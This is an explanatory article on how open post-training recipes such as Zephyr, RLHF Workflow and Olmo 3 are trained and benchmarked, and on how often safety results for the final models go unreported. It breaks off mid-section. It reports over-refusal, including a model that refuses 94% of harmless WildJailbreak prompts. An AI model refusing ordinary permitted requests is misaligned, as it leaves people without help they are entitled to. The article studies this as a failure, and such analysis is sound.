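# Why open post-training recipes are tuned for chat benchmarks while safety goes unmeasured

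## How open post-training recipes are made and scored

Post-training is all the training a language model gets after it has learned to predict text. Before post-training, it is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. An open recipe is a post-training method that its developers publish with enough data, code and settings for others to repeat it. Zephyr (2023), Tülu 3 (2024) and Olmo 3 (2025) are well-known examples, and other groups reuse them in whole or in part.

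Developers who publish a recipe also publish scores for the model they release. The scores usually cover mathematics, coding, general knowledge and chat. Many recipes include training examples meant to make the model safer, but some of these are published without results on whether the released model helps with harmful requests. This gap is easy to miss because developers can address safety at several stages of a recipe, and readers can mistake a high chat score for a measure of the whole model.

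### From base model to assistant

Most recipes begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to reproduce the answers. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) retraces the Tülu 3 recipe as the Allen Institute for AI reused it for its OLMo 2 models. It describes SFT as ordinary next-word prediction on pairs of prompts and responses. The institute's next model family includes a 7-billion-parameter "Think" version, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists about 2.27 million SFT prompts for this version. Three safety datasets supply 89,642 of them, or about 4%. Another model, DeepSeek R1, wrote the answers to those safety prompts.

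Imitation needs good answers, and people often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an excellent one. The next ingredient is therefore preference data, which consists of a prompt, two answers and a label marking one as better. A much-reused example is HH-RLHF, the "helpful and harmless" dataset that Anthropic released in 2022. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes each entry as a conversation, two possible replies from an early Claude model and a human's choice between them. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) puts the dataset's size at 338,704 conversations from 143 people.

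A label records which answer won, though not by how much. To get from labels to scores, developers use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Suppose every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a score $r(x,y)$. The probability that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

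The probability that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. An answer that scores 2 beats one that scores 1 with probability $\sigma(1)$, about 73%, and the same holds for scores of 12 and 11.

A reward model is a language model with its last layer replaced so that it outputs a single score. Developers train it to maximize the probability of the recorded choices under the Bradley-Terry formula. In the classic procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the assistant then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training pushes the assistant towards higher scores. A penalty, weighted by $\beta$, keeps the assistant close to its starting point, because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data.

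This procedure is costly and hard to tune. Dong and colleagues count four models that have to sit in memory at once: the assistant, a frozen copy of it, the reward model, and a further network that estimates future reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to drop the separate reward model. Their derivation has three steps:

1. The assistant that best balances reward against the penalty has a known form. It is the frozen copy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and then divided by a constant $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to one.
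2. Solving that expression for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The constant is very expensive to compute.
3. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the constant cancels.

What remains is the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO), the quantity that training makes as small as possible. Let $\pi_\theta$ be the model in training, and let $g(y)$ be the log-probability that an answer has gained over the frozen copy:

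$$g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ the loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big).$$

In a made-up example with $\beta = 0.1$, the value Dong and colleagues use, the frozen copy gives the preferred answer a log-probability of −40 and the rejected answer −38, so it slightly favors the rejected answer. Before training, the two models are identical, so both gains are zero and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) = 0.693$. Some steps later, the model in training gives the preferred answer −36 and the rejected one −42. The preferred answer has gained 4 and the rejected one has lost 4. Multiplied by 0.1, these changes give implied rewards of +0.4 and −0.4, a difference of 0.8, and the loss drops to $-\log \sigma(0.8) = 0.371$. If training had moved both answers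 the other way by the same amount, the loss would have risen to 1.171. Each pair's weight in the update also depends on how wrong the model still is. The weight is 0.50 at the start, 0.31 after the right move and 0.69 after the wrong one.

This loss has no term for harm. DPO trains the model towards whichever answers the labels favour, whether those are refusals of dangerous requests or fuller answers, so the source of the labels matters a good deal. Dong and colleagues had a reward model pick the best and worst of several answers from the current assistant, ran DPO on the new pairs, and repeated the cycle three times. Ettinger and colleagues used no judge for the Think model. For each of 200,000 prompts, they took the preferred answer from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model and the rejected one from a Qwen 3 model about fifty times smaller. Of those prompts, 11,881 came from safety datasets,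 and there too the label favours the stronger model's answer, whether or not it is the safer one.

The last common stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains the model on tasks with checkable answers. For a mathematics problem, a program returns 1 if the model's answer matches the known one and 0 if it doesn't. For code it runs tests, and for an instruction such as a word limit it checks that the answer complies. The Olmo 3 method has the model answer each prompt several times and compares each reward with the group's average. If three of eight answers are right, the average is 0.375, so a right answer counts as +0.625 and a wrong one as −0.375, and training makes the right ones more likely. For this stage of the Think model, Ettinger and colleagues list 104,869 prompts covering instruction following, mathematics, coding and general chat, but none for safety.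 For general chat, a judge model (a language model that grades other models' answers) supplies the reward.

### What changed between 2023 and 2026

The standard order of post-training stages has changed quickly. Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, a conversation between two researchers who built Olmo 3's post-training, traces this change from 2022, when the standard sequence was SFT, a reward model, and reinforcement learning against that model. Most open projects in 2023 lacked the resources for it. Dong and colleagues credit Zephyr with popularizing plain DPO among these projects, using one round of training on a fixed set of preference pairs, with ChatGPT as the teacher. Tülu 3 added reinforcement learning on checkable tasks (RLVR) in November 2024, and SFT, DPO and RLVR became the standard open recipe.

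Several recipes from 2025 and 2026 still follow this order, including both the Think and Instruct versions of Olmo 3. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reuses Olmo 3's SFT stage, with 2.1 million examples, and its DPO stage, with 150,000 pairs, but leaves out reinforcement learning. The open Apertus 1.5 model uses a different order, according to *Represented but misread* (2026), with reinforcement learning between SFT and DPO and a final alignment stage after them.

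Developers with more money now use different recipes. DeepSeek R1 made large-scale reinforcement learning central to its recipe in January 2025, and DPO has since largely disappeared from the leading recipes. The 2026 recipes for MiMo Flash V2, DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra all train a specialist model for each field, then merge the specialists into one general model. During merging, the general model writes an answer and learns to match the relevant specialist's probabilities for each word. Current recipes have more stages than those of 2023, rely far more on answers and labels from other models, and focus much more on tasks that a program can mark.

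### How chat benchmarks produce a score

A chat benchmark ranks models by which answers people, or a judge model used in their place, rate higher. Four such benchmarks recur in papers on open recipes.

MT-Bench, the smallest of these benchmarks, has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, roleplay, mathematics and coding. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues wrote them by hand for *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). Each question has a follow-up; for example, one asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and its follow-up asks for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with A. GPT-4 grades each reply from 1 to 10, and the score is the average of all the grades. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human choices more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agree with each other, although it has biases, for instance towards long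 answers.

AlpacaEval 2 has 805 single-turn prompts. A judge compares the model's answer to each prompt with an answer from a fixed version of GPT-4. The score, called the win rate, is the share of comparisons the model wins. Most papers quote a length-controlled version, which corrects for the judge's tendency to favor long answers. The score also depends on how the judge is configured. Dong and colleagues report a length-controlled win rate of 31.3% for their final model under one configuration and 37.2% under another. Ettinger and colleagues replaced the usual judge with GPT-4.1, so readers cannot safely compare their AlpacaEval scores with older ones.

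Arena-Hard works in a similar way with 500 difficult prompts from real users. A GPT-4 judge compares the model's answer with a baseline answer from a different version of GPT-4 (*Replacing Judges with Juries*, 2024). The judge is instructed to write its own answer before comparing the two (*JudgeBench*, 2024).

Suppose a model is compared with the baseline on ten prompts, and it wins six, loses three and ties one. A tie counts as half a win, so the model's win rate is (6 + 0.5) / 10, or 65%.

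Chatbot Arena has neither a fixed baseline nor fixed prompts. Visitors to a website type whatever they like, read answers from two anonymous models, and vote for one, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site shows the models' names only after the vote. By January 2024 it had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people. To turn the votes into a ranking, Chiang and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry formula again, this time with one score per model:

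$$P(m \text{ beats } m') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,\xi_{m'} - \xi_m}}.$$

Leaderboard operators choose the scores $\xi$ that best fit all the votes together, so they can rank two models that were never compared directly. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) notes that this requires an unbiased choice of which models to compare and a chain of comparisons linking every model to every other. The published scale follows chess ratings, where a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, according to *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026). A steady 65% win rate therefore corresponds to a lead of $400 \times \log_{10}(65/35)$, or about 108 points.

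So the Arena ranks models with the same formula that DPO uses. Preference optimization makes a model more likely to win a comparison between two answers, and a chat benchmark counts how many such comparisons it wins. The training therefore closely matches the test, whatever the developers intended when they chose the data.

### Unsafe answers and needless refusals

A safety benchmark gives a model a fixed set of prompts to test whether it helps with harmful requests. The version of HarmBench that Ettinger and colleagues ran has 320 harmful prompts on subjects such as cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, misinformation and harassment. A classifier called WildGuard labels each output as safe or unsafe. SORRY-Bench and AILuminate also use a model to grade answers to risky prompts. Latif, Dailey and colleagues ran both in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*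 (2026). SORRY-Bench has its own judge, a small Mistral model that decides whether an answer fulfils the request. For AILuminate, Latif and colleagues used the classifier Llama Guard 2 to label the answers and converted the results into unofficial grades from "Excellent" to "Poor". For their main comparison, they used a single judge model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to label the answers to both sets.

The basic result is the unsafe rate, the share of answers to harmful requests that the judge finds to give real help. With $n$ prompts and $K$ answers to each,

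$$U = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} h(x_i, y_{ik}),$$

where $h$ is 1 if the judge finds substantive help towards the harmful goal and 0 if it does not. Fifty prompts with two answers each, 12 of them unsafe, give an unsafe rate of 12%. For models that show their reasoning, Latif and colleagues also count harmful detail in the reasoning, since a model may spell out a dangerous method there and then refuse in its final answer.

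An unsafe rate is hard to interpret without knowing the benchmark and the judge. Latif and colleagues, counting only final answers, measured unsafe rates on SORRY-Bench of 39.0% for the Olmo 3 base model and 3.9% for the finished Instruct model. On AILuminate, with the same judge, the rates were 35.4% and 9.8%, so the Instruct model's rate was more than twice as high as on SORRY-Bench.

The unsafe rate also has a blind spot. Imagine a model that replies "I can't help with that" to everything. Its unsafe rate is zero, a perfect result, and it is useless. To catch this, a tester needs harmless prompts as well, and a second number:

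$$O = \frac{\text{harmless prompts refused}}{\text{harmless prompts asked}}.$$

The over-refusal rate is the share of safe prompts that a model refuses, and it is usually measured with XSTest. The test has 250 safe prompts that borrow the wording or form of dangerous ones, such as a question about how to kill a stuck computer program, and 200 unsafe prompts. A model that refuses everything has an over-refusal rate of 100% and an accuracy of 44%, because it gets only the 200 unsafe prompts right.

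Real models come close to this caricature. Ettinger and colleagues tested several on WildJailbreak, a set of 2,000 harmful and 250 harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks (wording meant to get past a model's refusals). The table gives their results for three models and adds two imaginary ones for comparison.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused (%) | Harmless prompts answered (%) | Average |
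|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything (imaginary) | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Answers everything (imaginary) | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| K2-V2 70B Instruct | 99.6 | 5.7 | 52.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 12.6 | 100.0 | 56.3 |
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | 71.7 | 92.3 | 82.0 |

On WildJailbreak, K2-V2 refused 94% of the harmless prompts, and Qwen 3 complied with 87% of the harmful ones. These are opposite failures, but the two models' average scores are nearly the same. K2-V2's tendency to refuse harmless prompts doesn't show up on XSTest either, where it scores a respectable 87.9. XSTest's safe prompts are innocent questions that resemble dangerous ones, while WildJailbreak's harmless prompts imitate attacks, and a model can answer one kind but refuse the other.

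Averaging over more benchmarks makes the problem worse. The headline safety score in *Olmo 3* is the mean of six benchmarks, and only XSTest and half of WildJailbreak penalise needless refusals. A model that refuses everything would score about 82, compared with 70.7 for the finished Olmo 3 Think 7B. K2-V2 would score 88.5 and Olmo 3.1 Think 32B 83.6, although hardly anyone would choose K2-V2's behaviour on harmless requests. A single safety score can therefore mislead as badly as no score, so evaluations need to report both the unsafe rate and the over-refusal rate.

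### Safety data, reward-model tests and final-model tests

A recipe may mention safety because its developers included safety data in training, tested the reward model for safety, or tested the final model for safety. Only a test of the final model measures how the model that people download behaves.

For *RLHF Workflow*, Dong and colleagues trained a reward model on a mix of ten public datasets. The mix includes 26,874 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, whose annotators judged helpfulness and safety separately, and 115,396 pairs from HH-RLHF. The copy of HH-RLHF they link to has "Helpful" in its name, so it probably didn't include the harmlessness comparisons. They then tested the reward model on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. In the safety category, their model was right 87.8% of the time, compared with 55.0% for an older reward model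 they used as a reference.

That is a good result for a reward model, and it shows that the model can usually tell a safer answer from a worse one when given both. In the recipe, however, the reward model only ranked answers that the assistant itself had written to 60,000 prompts from general instruction datasets. If few of those prompts were harmful, or if all the answers to a harmful prompt complied, the rankings could do little to make the assistant safer. The published results do not show what the assistant learned about harmful requests. Dong and colleagues tested the final model on nine benchmarks, none of which measures safety: AlpacaEval 2, MT-Bench, Arena-Hard, and six for mathematics, knowledge, reasoning, coding and truthfulness.

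*Olmo 3* uses safety data in both SFT and DPO. It has no separate reward model to test, since programs and a judge model supply the rewards. Ettinger and colleagues tested the final models on the six benchmarks they had watched during development and four they had held back. They reported every result, including poor ones such as the 7B Think model resisting only 23.4% of the prompts in a well-known family of jailbreaks.

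Even here, safety played a smaller part in the published evidence for design choices. Ettinger and colleagues decided what to put in the SFT mix by training a model on a small base set, adding one kind of data at a time, and comparing scores. Adding safety data raised the AlpacaEval score from 19.0 to 33.0 and the average over nine benchmarks from 39.2 to 40.9. All nine measure knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding, instruction following or chat, so the comparison justifies the safety data by its effect on those abilities, not on safety.

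The same distinction applies to the newest recipes. The specialists used to train MiMo Flash V2 include a safety teacher as well as teachers for search, code, mathematics and reasoning. Like a safety dataset, a safety teacher is part of training, and merging can lose some of a teacher's abilities. The two researchers on Interconnects noticed in Nvidia's figures for Nemotron 3 Ultra that the merged model usually performed significantly worse than its specialists. Developers can find out how much of a safety teacher's safety behavior carries over to the merged model only by testing that model.

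## How often safety results are missing from papers and model cards

The concern about open recipes is that developers train on safety data and publish chat scores but report no safety result for the final model. No published study appears to count how many recipes do this. Researchers have instead examined what papers do with HH-RLHF, how many model cards mention risks, and how many release reports evaluate harmful content. Their counts leave little doubt that many models are released without a safety result. These counts don't give a rate for open recipes, because most cover models of every kind and several treat a one-line warning much like a test score.

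### Papers that cite HH-RLHF

Anthropic built the HH-RLHF dataset partly to make models less harmful, so papers that cite it are a natural place to look for safety tests. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) surveyed how other researchers had used it. By then, the paper that introduced the dataset had more than 1,000 citations, and Hugging Face, where most developers publish open models, listed more than 200 models trained on the data. Chehbouni and colleagues selected 100 of the citing papers using Google Scholar's relevance ranking, which takes account of citations, venue and date. For each paper, they recorded its field, why it cited the work, whether it used the data, and whether it mentioned a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness.

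Fewer than half of the 100 papers were about safety. Chehbouni and colleagues conclude that most used the dataset as a benchmark for preference optimization or cited it as background, which they find odd for a dataset meant to make models safer. The papers' abstracts use words such as "reward" and "performance" more often than "safety" or "alignment". Half the papers mention the trade-off between helpfulness and safety, and they tend to present it as unavoidable, although it may come from flaws in the data.

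Nearly all of that majority are background citations. The published list classifies 95 papers, of which 79 cite the work without using the data. Eight of the other 16 use the data for safety, by training or evaluating a model or building a new dataset. The remaining eight use it to benchmark an optimization method, "without any safety considerations".

That even split is the closest available estimate of how often safety results are omitted, but it is weak evidence. Even a random sample of 16 papers would be consistent with a true share anywhere between about 25% and 75%, and this sample wasn't random, because a relevance ranking favors well-known papers. Some of the 16 aren't recipes. One of the optimization papers is about the "tuned lens", a way to read a model's predictions from its middle layers, and one of the safety papers presents a tool that generates jailbreaks. Another safety paper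 is Meta's report on Llama 2, whose data and training details are not fully public. The survey also records why researchers used the data, not whether they published a safety score for the model they trained.

### What model cards mention

Many models on Hugging Face have no research paper, so the model card is often the only place where a safety result could appear. Several groups have counted how many cards mention risk. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) examined which sections developers had filled in across about 32,000 cards. *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) searched 450,000 cards from July 2024 for any mention of risks. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) checked 100 varied cards for eleven kinds of content, including safety evaluation.

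Two studies from 2026 used automated methods. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) searched the cards of the 500 most downloaded models for safety-related keywords from a list by the US standards agency NIST. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) narrowed 2.9 million models to the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. They ran a program that builds a structured inventory from each model's public information, then checked which fields it had filled.

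| Source | Sample | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 models with over 100 downloads | A safety-risk field that the program could fill | 9.8% |
| Rao and colleagues | 450,000 cards | Any mention of risks | 14% |
| *What's documented in AI?* | 32,000 cards | A section on risks and limitations | 17% |
| *What's documented in AI?* | Its 100 most downloaded models | A section on risks and limitations | 39% |
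| *AI Transparency Atlas* | 100 varied cards | Content on safety evaluation | About 65% |
| *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* | 500 most downloaded models | Safety-related keywords | 75.2% |

The shares range from about 10% to 75%, and two differences explain much of the range. First, popular models are better documented. In the 32,000-card study, the top 100 were more than twice as likely as the average card to have a section on risks. Second, the criteria for counting vary. A keyword search would count a card that reads "we have not evaluated this model for safety." The inventory program, by contrast, probably misses a good deal that a human reader would find, since it found a meaningful description for only 211 of the 97,940 models.

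Risk sections in model cards don't always contain useful information. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) examined 4,546 cards from 2022 or earlier that had a risk section and found no risk information in 367 (8%) of those sections. Among the 100 most downloaded models in *What's documented in AI?*, 89.2% of the completed limitations sections included disclaimers. *AI Transparency Atlas* found that cards often covered safety evaluation superficially.

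Much of the text is also copied from other cards. Rao and colleagues found that about 64,000 cards mentioned risks, and that 96% of these had text identical to that of an initial set of 2,672 cards. Some of this copying is harmless, since a developer who trains an existing model further may keep its card, but the copied text describes the model before the developer changed it. About 300,000 other models on the site had no card.

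Roughly a quarter of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face probably have no safety score on their cards. This estimate is indirect, because none of these studies counts unsafe rates or any other test result, but a card with no safety keyword is very unlikely to contain a safety score. The true figure must be higher, because many of the remaining cards contain only a warning. Even the true figure would not be specific to open recipes, because Hugging Face also hosts speech recognizers, image generators and text classifiers, and testing many of these with harmful requests would make little sense.

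### What developers report at release

Developers may publish safety results in a technical report or blog post but leave them off the model card. For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) therefore searched developers' websites for all three types of document. They scored 186 release reports on general-purpose generative models in seven areas, including bias, privacy and environmental impact. In each area, a report got 0 for no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result such as a benchmark score, and 3 if it also explained the method well enough for readers to interpret the result.

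The area closest to safety is "sensitive content", which covers hate speech, targeted violence and similar material. Of the 186 reports, 93 included no evaluation of sensitive content and 125 included none of bias. Developers still covered sensitive content more consistently than any other area.

Half of the 186 reports scored zero, but the share without a concrete result must be higher, because a vague sentence such as "we check for toxicity" earns a 1. Multiplying the study's average score for sensitive content in each quarter by that quarter's number of models gives a total of 170 points, all from the 93 reports that scored above zero. If each of those had given a concrete result, worth at least 2 points, the total would have been at least 186 points. At least 16 reports therefore contained only a vague mention, which leaves at most 77 of the 186 reports, or 41%, with a concrete result.

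The same averages have not improved over time. The mean score for sensitive content was 0.92 for models released in 2023, 0.95 in 2024, and 0.81 in the first three quarters of 2025.

Groups known for open recipes do not score especially well. The Allen Institute for AI, which made Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, averaged 0.83 on sensitive content, and Hugging Face, which made Zephyr, averaged 0.60. Google averaged 2.0, Meta 1.75, and the Chinese developers Z.ai and DeepSeek 1.43 and 1.2. Each average covers only a handful of releases, some of them old, so it is a poor guide to a developer's latest recipe. Olmo 3's safety results, for instance, are far more detailed than the 0.83 average would suggest.

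This study is also an imperfect match for the question, because sensitive content is not the same as help with harmful requests, and Reuel and colleagues left out reports by outside testers on subjects such as biological weapons. A developer could have tested dangerous requests carefully and still scored zero. Outsiders may also have tested a model whose developer did not. Third-party evaluations averaged 2.64 across the seven areas, compared with 0.77 for developers' own reports. Part of that difference comes from the search method, because the researchers found third-party work by looking for evaluations in these areas but counted a developer's report even if it contained none.

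### The AI Index table

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists seven leading models from 2025 and marks which of nine capability benchmarks and nine responsible-AI benchmarks their developers reported. Of the 63 possible results in each category, developers reported 36 for capability and five for responsible AI. Three of the five were for Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.2 and Mistral 3 Large had one each. The developers of Gemini 3, DeepSeek-V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4.1 reported none of the nine responsible-AI benchmarks, and Grok 4.1's developer reported none of the nine capability benchmarks either.

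The table covers seven models from frontier developers, none of which comes from an open recipe. Three of them, DeepSeek-V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral 3 Large, have downloadable weights. Together, these three have 12 marks for capability and one for responsible AI, which suggests that the imbalance is not limited to small projects with little money.

An empty cell in the table means that the developer did not report that particular benchmark. Stanford HAI notes that the large companies run internal evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), but rarely publish results on a shared set of tests. The table's nine benchmarks include SimpleQA, which measures factual accuracy, and BBQ, which measures bias, but not XSTest or WildJailbreak. It therefore leaves out any results developers report on those two, as Ettinger and colleagues did for Olmo 3. The table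 is good evidence that developers share no standard for safety results, but weaker evidence that they publish none.

### Zephyr: a stated omission

Unlike the large counts, individual recipes let a reader check what the developers trained on and what they tested. Zephyr is the clearest early example. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) on Hugging Face's H4 team aimed to turn Mistral 7B, a small open base model, into a good assistant without any human labeling. H4 stands for "Helpful, Honest, Harmless, Huggy".

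The recipe has two steps, and both use data from larger models. SFT used UltraChat, 1.47 million conversations written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the team filtered to about 200,000 with an emphasis on helpfulness. DPO used UltraFeedback, which has 64,000 prompts, each with four answers that GPT-4 had rated on qualities such as instruction following, honesty and helpfulness. The team marked the answer with the highest average rating as preferred and a random one of the other three as rejected. Training took two to four hours on 16 GPUs.

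Zephyr's main result was a score of 7.34 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.86 for Llama 2 Chat 70B, which is ten times larger and was trained by Meta with extensive human feedback. On AlpacaEval, Zephyr won 90.6% of comparisons against an older OpenAI model, slightly behind Llama 2 Chat's 92.7%. The team also ran four multiple-choice tests of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness to check that the chat training had not damaged other abilities.

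At the end of the introduction, Tunstall and colleagues say that their main concern is helpfulness and that they do not consider the models' safety, "such as whether they produce harmful outputs or provide illegal advice". They explain that good synthetic safety data is harder to produce, and they leave the subject for future work. They state this scope clearly and honestly, so Zephyr does not fit the pattern of a recipe that includes safety data but leaves out the test. A shortage of training data is a reason not to train for safety, but it does not explain the lack of a safety test, which needs only a set of prompts and some way of judging the answers.

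A caveat like this is also easy to lose. The following year, Dong and colleagues reprinted Zephyr's MT-Bench score in a comparison table for *RLHF Workflow*, next to scores for models that had received safety training. The table has columns for size, training method and three chat benchmarks, but no note that Zephyr's developers had set safety aside.

### RLHF Workflow: a test of the wrong model

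*RLHF Workflow* is closer to the pattern. Its opening paragraph describes human feedback as a way to make models helpful, harmless and honest, and its recipe includes safety data. Dong and colleagues considered two mixes of preference data for their reward models. The smaller one combines HH-RLHF, a set of Reddit comments, a set of summaries and UltraFeedback. The larger one is the mix of ten datasets described earlier, which also includes PKU-SafeRLHF.

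HH-RLHF appears in both mixes, but this is weaker evidence of safety data than its name suggests, because the larger mix probably includes only the helpful part. Chehbouni and colleagues count 118,263 pairs in the helpful part of the training set and 160,800 in the whole set. The recipe has 115,396 HH-RLHF pairs after filtering, which fits the smaller number. If so, most of the explicit safety judgments came from PKU-SafeRLHF, whose pairs make up only about 3% of the mix.

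Training raised the reward model's score on RewardBench's safety category to 87.8%. Llama 3 8B Instruct, the model it started from, picked the better answer 71.3% of the time when the researchers only prompted it to judge. A second version, which reads both answers together and predicts the winner, reached 89.7%. Dong and colleagues credit the extra safety data and a stronger base model for their reward model's lead over the older one they used as a reference.

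The paper's abstract, main tables and appendix list only chat and academic benchmarks for the final model. No table gives an unsafe rate or an over-refusal rate for any version of the assistant. Between SFT and the end of training, the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 10.2% to 31.3%, the Arena-Hard score from 5.6 to 29.1, and the MT-Bench score from 7.69 to 8.46.

Dong and colleagues took care with their evaluation. They ran the six academic benchmarks because preference training can damage a model's reasoning and truthfulness. They noticed that answers were getting longer, traced this partly to the reward model, and trained a second version with a length penalty. They rejected a version that scored nearly 45% on AlpacaEval 2 because its academic scores had fallen. They warn that small models can overfit to benchmarks, and they selected the final model using human judgments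 on some randomly chosen prompts. When they looked at individual answers to see what had improved, their examples included an explanation of gremolata, an Italian garnish, and a list of exercises for beginners.

The missing experiment would have been a modest addition, because the team already had an SFT model, an ordinary DPO model and the final model, all from the same base. Running one safety benchmark and one over-refusal test on all three would have shown whether the reward model's safety judgments affected the assistant. All the safety figures in the main results measure how well a model judges other models' answers, and a hurried reader could easily mistake the 87.8% for a measure of the assistant's own safety. The paper appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a peer-reviewed journal.

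### Comparing recipes

The table compares these two recipes with two cases in which developers did test the final model for safety: Olmo 3 Think 7B, and a set of small models that Chehbouni and colleagues trained on HH-RLHF with DPO as part of their audit of the dataset. The small models are research models, not a recipe for a usable assistant, but Chehbouni and colleagues used a standard training method and published their evaluation code.

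| Recipe | Safety data | Chat scores | Safety test of the final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B (2023) | No dedicated safety set | MT-Bench 7.34, AlpacaEval 90.6% | None; the paper says it does not consider safety |
| RLHF Workflow 8B (2024) | In the reward model's training data | MT-Bench 8.46, AlpacaEval 2 31.3%, Arena-Hard 29.1 | None; safety score for the reward model only |
| GPT-2, Pythia and OPT trained on HH-RLHF (2024) | Full HH-RLHF, in SFT and DPO | None | XSTest, a larger variant of it, and a toxicity test |
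| Olmo 3 Think 7B (2025) | In SFT and DPO | AlpacaEval 2, with a newer judge | Ten safety benchmarks |

Zephyr's AlpacaEval figure comes from the first version of the benchmark, which used a weaker baseline, so it is not comparable with the figure for RLHF Workflow.

RLHF Workflow is the only recipe that includes safety data and reports chat scores but has no safety test of the final model. Zephyr has neither safety data nor a safety test, and acknowledges this. Chehbouni and colleagues report safety results but no chat scores for the HH-RLHF models, because they were studying how the dataset affects safety rather than promoting an assistant. Olmo 3 includes safety data, chat scores and a safety test of the final model, which shows that an open recipe can report both chat and safety results, at least when an institute with a large team develops it.

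The four cases in the table were chosen as examples, so they cannot show how often safety results are missing. The two recipes without a safety test were included to illustrate the problem, and Olmo 3 because its safety reporting is unusually complete. The table also omits the well-known open recipes and data mixes Tülu 3, SmolLM3, Hermes 4 and TuluTalk, and it includes no recent Chinese release. It cannot show whether reporting has improved since 2023, or whether Olmo 3 is typical of newer recipes.

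### How to count the omission directly

A direct count would need a list of recipes that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of which are interesting. One way to build it is to take every language model on Hugging Face above some number of downloads, keep those whose developers published their post-training data and code, and draw a random sample. Models that share a recipe should count once, because otherwise a popular recipe with hundreds of derivatives, each with a copy of the same model card, would dominate the result.

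Two people would then read each recipe's paper, appendix, card and release post, and record four things separately:

- whether the training data for the assistant or its reward model includes safety examples
- whether the developers report a chat score
- whether they report a safety result for the reward model
- whether they report an unsafe rate, an over-refusal rate, or both, for the final model

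The omission rate is the share of recipes with safety data and a chat score that have no safety result for the final model. Suppose the readers find 60 recipes with both safety data and a chat score, and 36 of these have no such result. The rate is $p = 36/60$, or 60%. The usual 95% margin of error for a random sample of $n$ recipes is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

which here comes to about 12 percentage points, so the true rate would probably lie between 48% and 72%. Getting the margin down to 5 points would take about 370 qualifying recipes, and there may not be that many.

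The hardest part of such a count would be deciding what qualifies as a safety result. Both Zephyr and RLHF Workflow report TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Some developers classify it as a safety benchmark, and a count that accepted it would credit both recipes with safety results, although neither paper shows how its model responds to a harmful request. HH-RLHF raises a similar problem, because a reader who sees the name may record safety data where developers used only the helpful part. Written rules would help, and so would having two readers score every recipe independently. Reuel and colleagues did this for 390 of their items and settled the disagreements by discussion.

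The readers should also record each recipe's release date and number of downloads, to show whether the omission is becoming rarer and whether it is mostly confined to small research projects that few people use or extends to the models people build on.

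## The view that leaderboards and publication reward chat scores

One explanation for the missing safety results is that authors gain nothing by publishing them. In its strongest form, the argument runs as follows:

1. Authors of a post-training recipe need a comparison that reviewers and users already recognize.
2. Chat benchmarks supply one as a single number, quickly and cheaply.
3. A safety result can lower a paper's standing and seldom raises it.
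4. Authors therefore work on the chat score and leave the safety result out.

On this view, a team with a deadline runs the tests its readers will ask about, and if readers never ask about harmful requests, the team skips that test. This can happen without anyone being careless about safety or hiding anything. The first two premises have reasonable support, but the third is mostly inference, because no study appears to have measured how reviewers respond to a safety result.

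### Why authors want a familiar number

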